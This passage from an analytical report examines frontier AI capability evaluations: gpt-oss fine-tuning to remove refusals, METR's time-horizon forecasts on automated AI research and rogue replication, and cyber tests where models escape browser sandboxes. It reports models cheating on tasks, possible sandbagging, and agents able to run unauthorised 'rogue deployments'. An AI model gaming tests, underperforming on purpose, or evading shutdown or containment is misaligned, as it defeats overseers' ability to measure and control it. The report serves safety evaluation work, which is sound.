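Even on The Last Ones, the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average but short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, also levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A flat curve like Sonnet's is much better evidence of inability than a low score at a single token budget, but it applies only to the scaffold that produced it, as GPT-4 Turbo's half-point solutions showed.

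### Testing the ceiling: gpt-oss

A developer can try to make a model as dangerous as possible before release, rather than wait for others to improve it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights and change them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous risk assessment for such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. The unmodified model did not reach "High", the company's threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could raise it to that level.

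In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, they trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

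The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero only because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on examples of that task. The fine-tuned version scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

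Fine-tuning the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises improved its results on professional-level ones only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per exercise. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as persistence and time management, in which the model had already been trained extensively.

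On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, including o3, so these tests could not measure the safety margin.

This was a much more demanding test than running the released model through a benchmark, but it could not establish the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that further pre-training might restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They ran the experiments on a near-final checkpoint that they considered similar in ability to the release version, so their conclusion about the released weights was carried over from an earlier checkpoint.

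METR (2025) reviewed the method and published its account in October. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented, including fine-tuning on data closer to the protocol test and showing how scores changed with run-time computation. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only what was feasible within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

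OpenAI only partly addressed the remaining urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. o3 fell short only on the protocol test, so the finding that it and similar models were below High may have depended heavily on that one benchmark. Without knowing the threshold *T*, outsiders can't tell how large the safety margin was.

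### Why released weights need a larger margin

When someone finds a better way to use a model, a company that runs it on its own servers can retest it, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, none of these steps affects the copies other people already have. Wallace and colleagues cite this lack of meaningful interventions after release as a reason to give more weight to how much a model adds to what attackers can already get.

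Released weights therefore need a safety margin that lasts longer. The developer of a hosted model might set a margin that covers six months of better elicitation, then retest. Once weights are released, a new test can't prevent misuse. If new techniques were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, a hosted model retested annually would need a threefold margin, but a released model would need a ninefold margin to cover two years and a 27-fold margin to cover three. Real gains would probably slow as people exhausted what a fixed set of weights could do, but the margin would still need to cover the total gain.

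The margin also has to cover changes that other people make to the model. METR notes that the gpt-oss assessment did not consider a better-resourced organisation, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes its version. An attacker who started from that version could need much less money and skill than was assumed in the original test.

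One counterargument is that old weights stop mattering once better ones are freely available. OpenAI relied partly on a similar point, because another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The comparison is useful, but it could justify every release in a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

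### Does a thorough first test solve the problem?

Naptime's large gains came from a very restrictive test, so a developer could reply that later techniques will add little if the first evaluation is thorough. There is good evidence for this. Companies have put a great deal of effort into coding scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but when METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither product did better than METR's default scaffolds. The flat curves on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench also support the developer's reply, as do the gpt-oss hacking results, in which a model with extensive agent training gained little from further agent training.

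Some people doubt that METR's results reflect ordinary use. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world coding came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it because METR doesn't test models inside them. METR replied under the post that it had tested both. Its comparison of these tools with its own scaffolds counts against the claim that the scaffolds are much worse, but it covers only two models and one kind of measurement, so it can't rule out that the tools help on other work.

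The hacking results are harder to reconcile with the reply. AISI's tests were thorough by the standards of the field, yet all ten models on its suite of shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A limit high enough to capture nearly everything an early 2025 model could do was also too low for models released that November, and evaluators could not have learned this by studying the older models. AISI points out that as prices fall, more people can afford larger budgets, so a capability that was too expensive to worry about when it was tested may become affordable later. None of these methods is guaranteed to reveal a model's best performance if the model underperforms on purpose.

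A thorough test can therefore justify a smaller allowance for ability it missed, but only for the domain and range of budgets it covered. The most convincing evidence would be scores that level off as the budget rises, under several scaffolds, with little gain from fine-tuning. In hacking, scores often keep rising with budget, so a developer should assume that a negative result will become outdated even if the weights never change.

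Anyone reusing an older result also needs to know how hard the evaluators tried, and often can't find out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* surveyed 61 model reports, papers and leaderboards that published scores on the benchmarks it studied. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, so readers can't tell whether a low score in those sources reflects the model's ability or the limit the evaluators set.

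## A six-month forecast from one model to the next: METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it also concluded that further "incremental" development of similar models was unlikely to create two particular dangers. In November it tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judged that the model was such an incremental development, and extended the conclusion by another six months. This is probably the most explicit published attempt to carry a negative result forward to later models, and enough time has passed to check it.

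### What METR claimed

The first danger was automated AI research, which METR defined as AI making researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's next models might be.

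METR defined incremental development as capability gains no greater than those from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant changes to the model's architecture or affordances (the tools and permissions available to it). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also looked for changes in training incentives, because rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning, for example, would make test results less trustworthy.

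METR acknowledged a weakness in this definition. It describes the later model by how much better it turns out to be, so nobody can tell whether the August claim covers a successor until somebody has tested it. A large jump would not contradict the claim, because it would not count as incremental. In November METR therefore switched to calendar time and forecast what OpenAI could reach in the next six months, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or increase in computation. That forecast can be proved wrong, which makes it much more useful to someone planning the next evaluation.

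### The time horizon

METR's forecast uses the time horizon, the measure that AISI also applied to its hacking tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, with the success rate set at 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For some tasks, it has only an expert's estimate of the length. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a program can check.

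AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes for GPT-5.

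A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for someone new to the project, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

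The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, much wider than the 25-minute gap between its estimate and GPT-5's. But most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same way, so METR could be more confident about the comparison than about either estimate. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though it got noticeably further in one of them.

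### How the forecast works

METR used a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data and redoing the calculation on each one. The forecast had three steps:

1. From each sample, METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years, together with a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It extended that growth forward from the model's estimated horizon, but started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release.
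3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections, so that only one in 40 was higher.

For April 2026, the result was 13 hours 25 minutes.

A rough calculation shows how cautious this projection was. It covers about seven months, including the extra 60 days. In that time, a horizon starting at 2 hours 42 minutes would reach about 5 hours 25 minutes if it doubled every seven months, the long-run trend, or about 9 hours if it doubled every four months, the more recent trend. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes, it would have to double every three months, or start at the top of the confidence interval and double about every six months.

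METR then rounded up, judging that most reasonable ways of extending the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was below the level needed for either danger. In the inequality *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*, it put a limit on the left-hand side and judged *T* to be higher, but gave no value for *T*. A later model with a horizon above 20 hours would therefore exceed the forecast, but that alone would not show that the model was dangerous.

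The percentile covers uncertainty about the growth rate and about which tasks happened to be in the test suite, but not some of METR's choices about scoring and task selection. METR found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test, and marked them as failures. It also found seven tasks that seemed to be broken. Counting the successful cheating as success and dropping the seven tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval was already higher than the worst case METR had projected for April, even though it described an existing model. METR still considered the result far from concerning, and it had good reasons for not counting cheating as skill. But under the more generous scoring, the projected worst case for April would have been well above 20 hours.

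The growth rate is probably the more reliable of the two inputs. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With that margin of error, METR's 13 hours 25 minutes could be anywhere from about 6 to 31 hours.

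Extending a trend in task length also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without this assumption and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate estimated partly from the easier range would tend to overstate later growth, which is the safer error when the forecast is meant as an upper bound.

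### From 20 hours to "low risk"

METR relied on the gap between benchmarks and real work to get from a test score to a judgement about risk. At a horizon of 20 hours, an agent would fail half the time on tasks of that length, such as writing a text-based adventure game to a specification. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so agents would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks. Agents also did worse outside the test suite. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Earlier in 2025, METR had found little or no productivity benefit when experienced open-source developers used AI, even on short tasks.

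METR's argument about the tenfold speed-up is partly arithmetic. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a researcher 15% as long as writing it would have, the work can go at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires all the remaining human effort to be under 10%, which in practice means agents that need hardly any review. METR thought this unlikely for agents that failed so often. It considered rogue replication even less likely, because an agent would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

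These arguments make the conclusion less sensitive to the exact number. They also depend on the assumption that the gap between tests and real work will stay wide for the next six months, which METR based on its experience with earlier systems.

### What METR took on trust

METR could test the model, but could not see how OpenAI had trained it or what else the company was building. It therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions, a method it had introduced with GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this "assurance checklist" with increasing its confidence that the GPT-5 results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the answers were as follows:

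| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the model hide information or mislead the evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than its predecessors at sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training computation, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
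| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and had shared any tool or elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
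| The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information |

METR assumed these statements were true and did not independently verify any of them. It could check a few indirectly. For example, it reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, partly with an automated monitor, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. METR called this evidence weak and thought the model could easily have recognised that it was being tested.

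Most of the assurances describe the model as it was in November. They support the starting point of the forecast, but a company can give all of them truthfully and change its training methods a month later. Only the confidential information about the 20-hour bound may have concerned OpenAI's plans, and outsiders can't judge it. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

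METR's checkpoint changed even during the two-week evaluation. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI later confirmed was the final version. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after that warning. However, it had identified the seven broken tasks from an earlier checkpoint's failures, and six of the ten attempts at the 20-hour projects also came from an earlier checkpoint.

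METR said that its conclusion did not cover a break in the trend. An algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could make the forecast wrong. METR had also been making such projections for only about eight months. It hoped to work with developers on ways to detect a break early.

### Did the number hold?

METR changed its test suite before anyone could check the forecast. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 3 hours 57 minutes on the new suite, almost 50% more than in November. Raising the forecast's upper bound in proportion would move it from 13 hours 25 minutes to nearly 20 hours.

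| Model | Release | 50% time horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

These figures are approximate, partly because in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. In February, OpenAI's models were at about half the original bound and a third of the adjusted one.

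Anthropic's models were further ahead. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon more than twice as long, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of this contradicts METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI. But if "below 20 hours by April" were applied to the whole industry, it would have had little or no margin left by the spring.

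The best later check on OpenAI is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR had allowed 60 days for models in use before their release, so a model that came out in June or early July is roughly what the April bound was meant to cover. Unfortunately, METR could not get a reliable measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent, and the result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

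| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The forecast held under the standard method. However, counting cheating as success rather than failure changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20 in June, compared with about 40% in November 2025. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Without the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

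As far as METR could measure, OpenAI's models stayed within the forecast's 20-hour bound. That is a modest success for a single forecast with a deliberately high bound. However, METR's tests could not measure reliably in the range around 20 hours, and a forecast like this is of little use as a warning if nobody can tell when a model has passed the bound.

The forecast's six months ended in mid-May 2026, but *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluation report on a newer OpenAI model until 26 June.

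### Did the risk conclusion hold?

The evidence suggests that METR's conclusion about risk held, which is a separate question from whether its numerical forecast did. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

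Estimates of how much AI helps people were also far below tenfold. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were a change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in their speed. METR suspected that even these figures were too high. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small pilot in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This single-task pilot compared one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

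Tests of judgement support the same conclusion. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. An AI system that can write excellent code but cannot choose a worthwhile experiment would still need researchers to direct it.

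METR's argument depended on a gap between tests and real work, and that gap also seems to have stayed wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is roughly right, a horizon of 20 hours on METR's tasks might correspond to well under an hour of ordinary research work. This supports METR's conclusion that the risk was low, but gives less support to its use of the time horizon to reach that conclusion.

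There is less evidence on rogue replication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the forecast period. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the report's core finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". This does not contradict METR's forecast, because running unauthorised inside a company for a while is much easier than surviving independently outside it, but it does suggest that the margin was shrinking.

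METR's tenfold threshold excludes smaller speedups that might matter. AI could make researchers three times faster, enough to shorten every later forecast, and METR's low-risk conclusion would still be correct. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report on similar grounds, for missing the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

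METR's next major assessments focused less on individual models than on how fast a company was improving them. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for a larger investigation between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

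METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

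Faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

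For Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast, its researchers may need to become more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computation for experiments, which AI assistants can't supply. The finding therefore doesn't show how close Anthropic is to METR's tenfold threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for acceleration.

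A forecast like METR's in 2025 is sensitive to the growth rate because growth compounds. With a doubling time of four months, a time horizon grows about 2.8-fold in six months. If progress is twice as fast, the doubling time is two months and the horizon grows eightfold. METR's 20-hour bound is 7.4 times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Models would take nearly 12 months to reach that bound at the slower rate and about 6 months at the faster rate. Subtracting METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models leaves about ten months and four months respectively, so only the slower rate leaves enough time for a six-month forecast.

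METR's bootstrap would not have protected against this because, like the prediction interval for the Epoch index, it assumes that past growth continues. This assumption is especially problematic when the danger is automated AI research. The forecast is meant to assess that danger, but if models are speeding up the development of their successors, the speedup itself breaks the trend, so a forecast that assumes no break assumes part of its conclusion.

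It is less clear how much the growth in time horizons has sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update, only slightly shorter than the four months METR was already considering a year earlier. METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

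Part of the difference may come from internal models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. After a single jump, a forecaster can start from the new level and keep the old growth rate, but if the rate itself has risen, safety margins calculated at the old rate will run out in fewer months than expected.

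METR had begun to move away from single-model forecasts before the acceleration became clear. In autumn 2025, it announced plans to assess whole companies periodically, using capability tests and information requested from the companies (METR, 2025). It now proposes to study directly how much AI automation is accelerating a developer's progress. Forecasters with access to that information could update their estimate of the growth rate as it changed, though the Anthropic redactions suggest that the public may not see the underlying evidence.

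## A jump between generations: GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

METR's low-risk conclusion about OpenAI's next models seems to have held for automated research, but a negative result for hacking did not carry over from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor. METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June 2026, shortly before the model's release. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for hacking ability but not "Critical", the next threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. On 1 September, less than ten weeks after METR published its evaluation, OpenAI announced that the successor, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical.

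### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the framework's definition. A model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days (flaws that a software's maker does not know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
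- devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

A hardened target is a system that its owner has deliberately made hard to attack. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they must be. No test score corresponds exactly to the threshold, so nobody could calculate how far below it Sol was.

In the same statement, dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this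 could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its research environments. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause affected some of its training too. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads had still not resumed by 18 August, and the largest planned training run was on hold.

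That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had shown Astra to be at the Critical level. The company released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards, and initially limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at this level.

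### Zero Energy: every run against none

Another comparison between the two models came three months after the release, on a new range built by AISI. It is harder than The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route in, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not intend. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

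GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version that OpenAI released in November, solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs.

Chance can't plausibly explain this result, though it could easily explain the difference between the two Mythos checkpoints. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and the two models were equally able, there would be only a 1 in 364 chance that all three failures in their 14 combined attempts were Sol's. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs also imply, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate on the range is at least 76%.

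The test was easier than a real attack. No security team was defending the network, and the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access. This weakens the claim that Astra can break into such a secure network from outside. The error may not affect the comparison with Sol, because Sol failed and may have had the same extra access.

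A shorter time limit would have made the jump look smaller. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have completed at most five of the 11.

### Smaller gains on graded tests

Before the release, OpenAI also had outside results from Irregular, the security firm that had studied token limits with AISI. Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the main set, FrontierCyber, as attacks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The other two sets are CyScenarioBench, which has ten long attacks with several stages, and the Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks.

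OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further comparisons, including one on ExploitBench. This benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version too, Astra ran its own code much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used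 them in its attacks. This means its lead over Sol can't come only from remembering published flaws.

Two other tests in the system card allow a numerical comparison. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, using 262 versions of 19 privately written programs. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, nearly all involving zero-days, modelled on types of software that OpenAI uses internally.

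Odds (the number of successes for each failure) are easier to compare across such different tests than percentages are. On easy FrontierCyber tasks, Sol's 14% corresponds to odds of 0.16 and Astra's 63% to odds of 1.7, about ten times as high.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs | Undefined |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
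| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Undefined |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% | Almost none |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 17.5-fold |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts per task | 68.7% | 99.2% | About 59-fold |

### How much of the jump lies in the tests?

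On Zero Energy alone, Astra appears to have gained an ability Sol completely lacked. On medium and hard FrontierCyber tasks, it appears substantially better at something Sol could already do, and on evasion it appears no better than Sol.

Moderate gains on each step probably explain some of the contrast, because they compound over a long attack. But CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and Sol completed 27% of its attempts there, so Sol may also have lacked some skill that Zero Energy specifically requires. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy has no planted route to find, so a model that couldn't do this kind of research might fail every time, however well it handled the other steps.

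The variation among the graded tests is also partly real, because Astra improved much more at some skills than at others. The largest increase, on SRE-Bench, is sensitive to single failures. Astra failed only two of the 262 tasks, and one more failure would have cut the increase from 59-fold to 39-fold. Scores on easy FrontierCyber tasks and evasion were far from both 0% and 100%, so those increases don't have this problem.

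FrontierCyber's difficulty labels would have been a poor basis for a safety margin. Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. A developer who assumed that a model must master easy tasks before making progress on hard ones would have taken Sol's low score on the easy tasks as a sign that it was far from doing anything dangerous.

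Irregular and OpenAI also got different results on hardened targets, which are central to the definition of Critical. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra did exploit a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the test had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to defeat.

OpenAI's own experts tried harder to draw out Astra's ability. They gave it web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working on parts of the problem), but no advice on how to proceed. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. In a separate test, it found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system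 within 12 hours.

Irregular had tested without internet access, which may explain why its results were weaker. If so, a developer relying only on Irregular's tests could have argued plausibly but wrongly that Astra was below Critical. OpenAI's published expert tests cover only two hardened targets, so concluding that Astra could attack "many" still required judgement. AISI later concluded that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

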